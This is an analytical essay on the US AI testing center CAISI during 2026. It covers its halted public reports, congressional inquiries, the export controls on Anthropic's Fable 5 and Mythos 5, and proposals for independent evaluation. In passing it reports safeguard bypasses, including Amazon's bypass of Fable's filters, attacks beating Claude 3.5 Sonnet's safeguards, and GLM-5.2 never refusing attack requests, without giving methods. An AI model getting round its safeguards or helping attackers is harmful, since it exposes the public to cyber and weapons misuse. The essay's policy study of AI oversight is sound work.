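Chinese developers publish little about the safety of their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading companies. Only 31 models had published safety results specific to them, and only nine had them by launch day. The companies may have run private tests, but customers cannot use unpublished results. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's assessment supplied information that the company had not. American demand for this information is growing. The Associated Press's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reported in July that Chinese models were making inroads in the United States.

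Anyone with enough computing power can also check much of the work by repeating the public tests. A downloaded model stays the same, unlike a hosted one, which a company can change at any time. CAISI named its public benchmarks, its agent software and the computing budget for each task. Before relying on its GLM-5.2 results, it reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. It also warned that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agents and budgets.

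## What is published and what is withheld

The center can disclose that a test took place, how the evaluators ran it, what they found, or what they advised the developer to change, and it can release any of these without the others. For example, OpenAI's system card for o1 disclosed that two governments had tested the model but gave none of their findings. NIST's draft guides explain how to run tests but do not report any.

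The table follows all four from the first tests to December 2026, and includes what developers disclosed.

| | 2024 | 2025 to May 2026 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | US AISI reported its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Developers named some tests; NIST gave a total of more than 40 | Anthropic mentioned a test of Fable 5's safeguards; CAISI's own reports showed that it had run Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 |
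| Method | Benchmarks, attempts, limits and repairs | Draft guides; details of the tests of Chinese models | Details of the tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3; a draft guide on uplift |
| Results | Scores with standard errors | Scores for Chinese models and the American models beside them | The same, but nothing new after July |
| Advice to the developer | Only that developers received the findings | Companies' accounts of flaws and repairs | None known |

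The center stopped publishing reports on new American models long before any known instruction to stop. NIST's list of the center's releases up to June 2026 includes no pre-deployment report after the one on o1, and the center does not seem to have explained why. Its advice to developers has always been the least visible part of its work. The public knows about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, for example, because OpenAI chose to describe them.

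### The halt of June 2026

On 11 May 2026, six days after the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link led to an error message and later to the center's site. News organizations had already reported the terms, so the removal concealed little.

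On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of these officials. The officials were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

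Nobody has published the instruction, so its scope is uncertain. Gizmodo describes a pause in public reports on CAISI's model reviews, which would include reviews of Chinese models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an order to stop reporting on the capabilities of "leading AI models", which might not cover Chinese models or tests of safeguards. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

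The administration finalized the order's framework for reviewing models in August, but in November the Associated Press still found that the center had stopped publishing its research. Either officials consider the order's implementation unfinished, or the pause has become indefinite without an announcement.

### Questions from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers, and he praised CAISI's work on Chinese models for helping businesses avoid unsafe products. He also accepted that the National Security Agency (NSA) should have a role in testing. The headline of his press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing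 Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), overstates the letter's request by omitting "to the extent possible".

Democrats in Congress began asking questions about the subject in August, according to the Associated Press. Five Democratic senators signed the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* of 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026), which is mostly about how the government decides to restrict a model. They asked what standards guide such decisions, what role CAISI and other agencies play, and whether independent experts could take part in benchmarking. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days.

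The senators also asked how officials record the changes they tell a developer to make to a model, including informal requests. Neither Budd nor the press had paid much attention to this kind of advice. It matters more when the adviser has power over the developer. A developer that can easily decline a suggestion from NIST's evaluators would find it hard to decline the same one from officials who might otherwise impose export controls.

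Ten days later Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and why the page about the testing agreements had disappeared (Khanna 2026). He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate".

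CAISI's reports support the complaint about propaganda. Its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but its July 2026 reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include no such results. Khanna called the omission a "refusal to publish findings", but CAISI may have stopped running the test.

Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. No reply to him or to the five senators appears to be public. In November, the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

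### What appeared after the halt

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), more than five weeks after the Journal's story. Other officials may have reviewed it during those nine days. Staff were evidently also still editing it, because it is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July.

The government at first continued to publish some results on American models despite the halt. The appendix to this assessment lists scores on nine benchmarks for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. They include hacking scores for Mythos Preview, published five weeks after fears about Mythos had reportedly led the government to stop such reports. CAISI measured the models' capabilities with the developers' outer filters switched off, but the public versions had them on.

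Six days later, the assessment of Kimi K3 disclosed less. UK AISI and CAISI mostly gave the American results in the text as averages. They wrote that four released closed models had completed the simulated attack on a company network, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts, but did not name the four. British policy was probably not the reason, since OpenAI had published UK AISI's scores for GPT-5.5 in April, and UK AISI published its own hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro by name in July. The change may have come from the American side, but the assessment was preliminary and may simply have omitted details.

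The later releases concern methods or come from other organizations. On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark on which the center had advised. According to FedScoop, the benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. On 24 November, 16 days after the Associated Press story, NIST released the center's draft guide to measuring uplift.

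NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which uses private test data, does not replace the center's reports. It began in late July under a different part of the agency, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), participation is voluntary, and the first three tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None appears to test hacking or help with weapons, so the public may learn nothing from the rankings about the risks that the center studies.

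In August NIST invited comments on another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a general approach to evaluating many kinds of AI applications. It is also guidance, and reports no test of a frontier model.

### What has stopped

The center still publishes research on methods, so the claim that it has "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. These dates support the narrower claim that it has stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. The Associated Press used this more exact description further down in its story.

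The center published its last pre-deployment report on an American model 18 months before the halt, so the halt cannot have ended that series, though it may have prevented it from resuming. Evaluations of Chinese models continued for six weeks after the Journal's story. The last new one appeared on 23 July, and the institutes revised it on 12 August.

The lack of new evaluations since then would be weak evidence of a continuing halt by itself, because CAISI also published no evaluation of a Chinese model between December 2025 and May 2026, a gap about as long as the present one. The center's home page is not a reliable guide either, since in late November NIST still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment there as news, but not the later one of Kimi K3. Two news organizations reported a halt, five months apart, which is better evidence. If they are right, the halt eventually extended to the evaluations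 of Chinese models too, which Budd had singled out for praise and the AI Action Plan had asked for.

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, about three weeks after the halt began, it described CAISI's favorable view of the model's safeguards. OpenAI's September system card does not mention the center. This could mean that developers have also stopped making such disclosures, but one card is weak evidence.

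### The unpublished framework

The White House has also withheld the rules of its own review. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported on 7 August that many details of the new process remained confidential. CBS News (2026) reported that the final version was still unpublished on 10 September.

The Protect Democracy Project, the nonprofit that had asked for the text, sued the government under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but allows agencies to withhold some kinds, including classified material, confidential business information and internal deliberations. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal, reported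 in early November, came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads.

A judge can still order the documents released if no exemption covers them. Agencies can often withhold drafts and internal advice, but courts have been less willing to let them hide a policy they have adopted and are applying. The Protect Democracy Project should therefore have a better chance of obtaining the framework's final text than records of the discussions that led to it.

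Any classified parts will be much harder to get. The June order calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability, and Budd noted that the order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. A company could therefore submit a model and not learn everything the government found. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI had the evaluators' findings before release.

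### The case for secrecy

The reported reason for the halt was that advanced models could help attackers. This justifies withholding a test result only if the result itself would help attackers, as a working jailbreak or a list of the pathogen questions a model answers correctly would. A score helps them much less. An attacker who reads that Mythos Preview builds better browser attacks than GPT-5.5 learns which model to try first, but the developers publish similar comparisons in their own system cards.

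This reason does not explain the government's choices well. July's most useful finding for an attacker was probably that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build attacks in CAISI's tests, since anyone can download that model and its developer cannot withdraw it. CAISI published this finding, but six days later it left the leading American models unnamed, even though those models have filters and their developers can ban users.

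A good argument for publishing the GLM-5.2 evaluation is that attackers would have learned about the model within days anyway, while defenders needed the warning. The same argument applies equally to most scores of American models already on sale. Secrecy is easier to defend for unreleased models, because outsiders could not have discovered a high hacking score for themselves, and it could show a foreign intelligence service which company's servers are most worth breaking into.

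Companies may also share more if the information stays confidential. In 2025 Anthropic gave the testers unfinished safeguards and lists of known weaknesses, which it probably would not have done if it expected the government to publish them. A company embarrassed by one report could refuse the next test.

Published scores do not seem to have driven companies away so far. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that known attacks got past the model's safeguards most of the time, and Anthropic later gave the testers more access. OpenAI, whose o1 scores were also public, called for a stronger center in the week before the halt, according to Gizmodo. But these were the two most willing companies. Meta had still not agreed to testing in June 2026, and the risk of a bad public score might make it more reluctant. Publishing only after a model's release, as the institutes did in 2024, removes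 part of this problem, because customers can then test the model themselves.

### The case for openness

Published numbers let outsiders find mistakes, such as the two conflicting hacking scores in the o1 report. Outsiders cannot repeat all of the center's work because they lack its private tasks and the versions of models with weaker safeguards. They can still run the public benchmarks on the released model, and a large difference from the center's scores would need an explanation.

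How much buyers would gain is less certain. The Associated Press compared the center with the agency that crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public. A car stays the same after its test, but a developer may replace a model within months, and a late report would then describe a product that few people still use. Most of the center's tests also concern national security threats, so the results are of little help to a hospital choosing software. The hijacking tests are an exception, because any business that lets an agent read its email needs to know how easily a stranger can take control of the agent.

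Federal buyers may get this information even if it is not published. NIST lists a memorandum under which CAISI supports evaluation when agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing office. Private buyers have no known equivalent to this arrangement.

Officials can brief legislators in secret instead of publishing their findings, and the five senators said they would accept a classified annex. But a senator who learns in a classified briefing that a model is dangerous cannot use that finding to argue publicly for a bill.

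Publication also makes it harder for officials to change a finding unnoticed. Critics told the Associated Press that they feared the center's findings might be changed or muted to please the industry. Publishing only some results gives weak protection against this, and can mislead readers if most of the published weaknesses are in Chinese models.

The five senators also argued on economic grounds that customers will turn to Chinese models if American ones can become unavailable without notice under unknown rules. They noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models on 12 June, but they did not name the lab. If it was Z.ai, the release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June explains the rise at least as well.

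Their argument holds regardless of the share price, since a company that cannot predict when the government will restrict a model has an obvious reason to keep a substitute ready. Publishing test scores would not remove that uncertainty, but publishing the rules for restricting models would reduce it, and most of those rules would not help a hacker. A developer might keep a model just below a published threshold, but the companies that submit models presumably know the threshold already, so secrecy mostly keeps it from their customers.

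## Who directs the center and what power its findings have

In 2026 the center had little independence and little authority. Independence depends on who can shape or suppress a finding, and authority depends on what follows once a finding exists. A university team that publishes a damning test has only independence, since no official can censor the test and no company has to act on it. A government office's findings may trigger a ban even if a minister has rewritten them. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was reportedly one of the officials who told the center to pause its public reports in June 2026. His reported role bears on the center's independence because he holds a White House post outside the Commerce Department.

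### Three heads between April and July

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the center, then dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department settled on Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. The Hill, as relayed in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, instead reported that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked at Anthropic.

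Anthropic's legal fight with the Defense Department, which began in February, explains Burns's dismissal better than a general worry about conflicts of interest does. Officials could reasonably object to a director who had worked for a company whose models the center tests, but Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and the reported objection concerned only Anthropic.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He resigned in July after about three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to announce a new director in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman took over as acting director. He was a former dean of engineering at Purdue University and had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier. The center still had no permanent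 head on 8 November, almost four months after Fall resigned, which fits poorly with a planned handover.

The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls was asking Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The requested increase is almost 18 times the center's annual budget.

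The center's small budget also affects its independence from the companies. In June, Anthropic promised government testers "a significant compute allocation" and technical staff to work alongside them. The center can probably run better tests with this help, but using it means relying on a company whose products it is judging.

### The line to the White House

The evidence for a new reporting line is thin. Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. No public evidence shows that anyone in that office has altered a finding.

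The president already heads the center's formal chain of command, which runs through Commerce Secretary Lutnick and NIST director Raman, so an informal line to the center gives the White House no new legal power. But it could make interference easier to hide. If Lutnick wanted to change a report, he would normally have to go through Raman, and a congressional committee could later question both men. If a White House aide telephoned the testers directly, a committee would have much less evidence to find.

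The reported arrangement would make White House influence routine, though the White House already had influence if the accounts of Burns's dismissal and the June pause are right.

### What the order of 2 June provides

The center cannot stop a release, so its findings have practical effect only if the developer or another part of the government acts on them.

In spring 2026 the administration considered a stronger system. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require vetting. They thought the administration could build a voluntary system with tools already available to the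 center and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, is voluntary and does not name the center. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to lead the work, in consultation with several White House officials and the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST. The May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

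The order's text in the Federal Register sets out how the system should work:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model passes it and becomes a "covered frontier model". The order lists several officials for the director to consult, but nobody from Commerce.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
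4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the government may have access more than 30 days before the public does. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. Biosecurity is one of the center's main subjects, so its voluntary agreements still cover risks that the order leaves out.

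CSIS regarded the order as a timid step. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order is more significant because, although it expressly rules out mandatory licensing, it creates a government benchmark for detecting dangerous models, which any workable mandatory system would need. That seems right, though a classified benchmark run by the NSA would make such a system hard for outsiders to check.

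The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized its voluntary AI testing framework but did not say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The center's role in the framework is unknown because the text is still secret.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration required licenses for two Anthropic models ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners.

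Relations were already tense between Anthropic and the administration, which had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The threat came after the administration learned that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said it had withdrawn the access without any such threat. Anthropic also maintained that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

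On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter imposing the controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

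The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours in between. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw, and senior officials called the controls a last resort (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. Anthropic did dismiss the finding as minor, which may have looked like a refusal to officials who considered it urgent.

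Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a license for exports that would not otherwise require one. It invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*. The department published no rule explaining the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications require.

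### What the center's tests contributed

Kessler also told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for that and pointed to the center, S&P Global reported.

Kessler's answer shows whose job it was to assess the models, but not that the center had assessed Amazon's finding before Lutnick sent the letter. The letter came less than a day after the first calls, which was enough time to repeat a known attack but not to examine a model's safeguards thoroughly. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, found only verbal evidence to support the controls and no report of an expert-led evaluation.

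Earlier tests by the center may have mattered more. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Someone must have compared the models' abilities to reach that view, and the center was an obvious source for the comparison. Its measurements could have shown why officials should worry about Mythos, though not whether Chinese intelligence was likely to obtain it.

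The center played a clearer part in the models' return. Anthropic reported that the center had judged both the old and the new safeguards favorably. The judgment on the old safeguards is awkward for the government, though Anthropic did not say when the center reached it. If it was before 12 June, officials either did not see the judgment or did not accept it. If it was later, the department had restricted the models before its own testers had settled the question.

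The decision to lift the controls was still Lutnick's. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns about access by foreign nationals. A better filter does not address that concern, so technical findings can explain only part of the reversal.

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The published accounts of that decision do not mention a test by the center.

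| Decision in 2026 | Who made it | Known part of the center's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Order on covered frontier models, 2 June | President Trump | None; the order gives NIST's director a consulting role |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Lutnick | Kessler pointed to the center, but no test of Amazon's finding before the letter is known |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | None reported |
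| Lifting of the controls, 30 June | Commerce Department | Favorable tests of the old and new safeguards |
| Framework for early access, 3 August | White House | Unknown |

The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing, and the libertarian Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Kessler gave them good grounds for this when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

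Ball and Frazier's legal point nevertheless held up, because the government has still not claimed a power to require tests before release. It instead used its power over foreign access, which in practice shut down the whole product. Calling this arrangement "licensing" is too favorable in one respect, since an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and usually a way to appeal.

More people also have a reason to influence a finding once it can take a product off the market. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own models, and it is not publicly known which other companies called officials that week. The center's independence would therefore matter more if its findings had more force.

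### A technical body with a basis in law

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set the process for restricting a model. The executive branch could act temporarily but would have to disclose its actions, and the company could challenge them in court. Congress might also be able to override the decision. Anthropic, the company with the most reason to object to the June controls, also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

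The events of June 2026 strongly support their position. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice and, according to the company's source, no details of the threat. A legal duty to put the evidence in writing would have forced someone to check whether weaker models could do the same thing, as Anthropic soon reported they could. Speed also matters, because a serious bypass could do harm within hours, but a temporary power with quick review would allow for that.

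Even with a legal process in place, a competent body is needed to test models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research and development center for this. The government pays for such a laboratory, but a university or other outside organization runs it, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The laboratory could avoid federal pay limits, which matters because new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much.

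A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares a full version to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up, so one announced now would open in mid-2028.

The White House could not dismiss such a laboratory's director as easily as it reportedly dismissed Burns. But the Commerce Department would still control the money and set the broad goals, and the proposal mentions complaints that the Energy Department had micromanaged its laboratories. An act of Congress would also give only limited protection. Garcia and Siegel Singh, in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Congress could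 probably protect a duty, such as publishing the center's results within a set time after release, more reliably than a person's job.

Lawmakers have started to address the broader problem. In June, the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override some state laws. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of the necessary rules. Neither bill appears to have become law, and it is unclear whether either would change the center's position.

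### Closeness to the president

The Associated Press also reported the opposite view, without naming anyone who holds it, that moving the center closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in 2026 give this view some support. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) listed the people shaping AI policy that June, including Lutnick, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It mentioned Fall only as holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad. According to PYMNTS, the White House also left the center out when it named the agencies involved in Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

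Even an independent office cannot affect decisions if the people making them forget to invite it. A technical adviser at the discussions in June might have asked whether Amazon's technique also worked on older models.

But influence at the White House shifted quickly. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favor before the dispute with Anthropic restored his standing. Bessent and Cairncross were quarreling over who should lead the response, and Sacks had given up his role in March. An office that relied on any one of them for influence could have lost it within months. White House officials also reportedly removed Burns and halted the reports. The informal reporting line has not yet led to a larger budget.

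Trump created another possible home for the center on 4 October, when he announced Super Intelligence Force. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). It has no statutory authority and is led by four officials, including Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

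The White House mentioned the AI task force when the Associated Press asked about the center, so the center's staff may now report to it, but nobody has confirmed this. If they do, the center would be close to people in power but would gain no legal authority. Being useful doesn't guarantee an agency a place on the task force, either. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was missing from the public discussion of the task force, although experts said its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

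### A lead for the security agencies

In its June order, the administration gave the security agencies the lead, and Senator Budd, who wanted the center to publish again, accepted that the NSA should have a role. The NSA knows attack methods that are not public and has cleared staff and secure facilities. Its specialists had already helped the center test o1's hacking ability in 2024. A $10 million office could not reproduce this expertise. The NSA is probably the best-placed body in the government to judge how much a model would help a capable foreign attacker.

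The NSA is a less obvious judge of everything else. It collects foreign intelligence as well as defending networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. The order also has the agency's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, two jobs that other testing systems usually separate. Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that this leaves nobody outside the NSA to catch mistakes.

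Liu proposes that existing government-funded laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies keep the final decision. These laboratories already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so NIST would publish them. The extra step would take up part of the access period, which is at most 30 days, but the laboratories could check the benchmark itself before any model arrived.

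The export controls support Liu's concern. Kessler acknowledged that they were imposed without interagency review, and the case against the models looked weaker after others examined it. The NSA did not make that decision, but a classified process with one final judge could produce the same kind of mistake, and outsiders would be less likely to learn about it.

### Accredited private evaluators

Garcia and Siegel Singh propose leaving the tests to private auditors under federal supervision. A clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. They compare this to how public companies' accounts are audited. Today a developer usually chooses its own outside testers, who may hesitate to offend a client. Under the proposal, an auditor would not lose its next assignment for writing a harsh report.

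Private testers have shown they can do some of this work. SecureBio and Irregular tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published more detail about their results on GPT-5.5 than about the center's. White House officials have no say over who runs these organizations.

The fee is the weak point because a developer that expects a bad result can decline to join, much as Meta had still not agreed to government testing in June. Private auditors would also lack the classified knowledge that makes some government tests worthwhile, unless the agencies gave them security clearances. And an auditor's finding would have no more legal force than the center's unless Congress or buyers required a passing result for something companies want, such as federal contracts.

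The administration seems to favor less supervision. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own organization for safety and security standards. Trump has asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not said how it would check their compliance. An industry body could move quickly and recruit at industry salaries. It would also let developers set the standards for their own models, and the calls that led to the June controls suggest that some might use those standards against one another.
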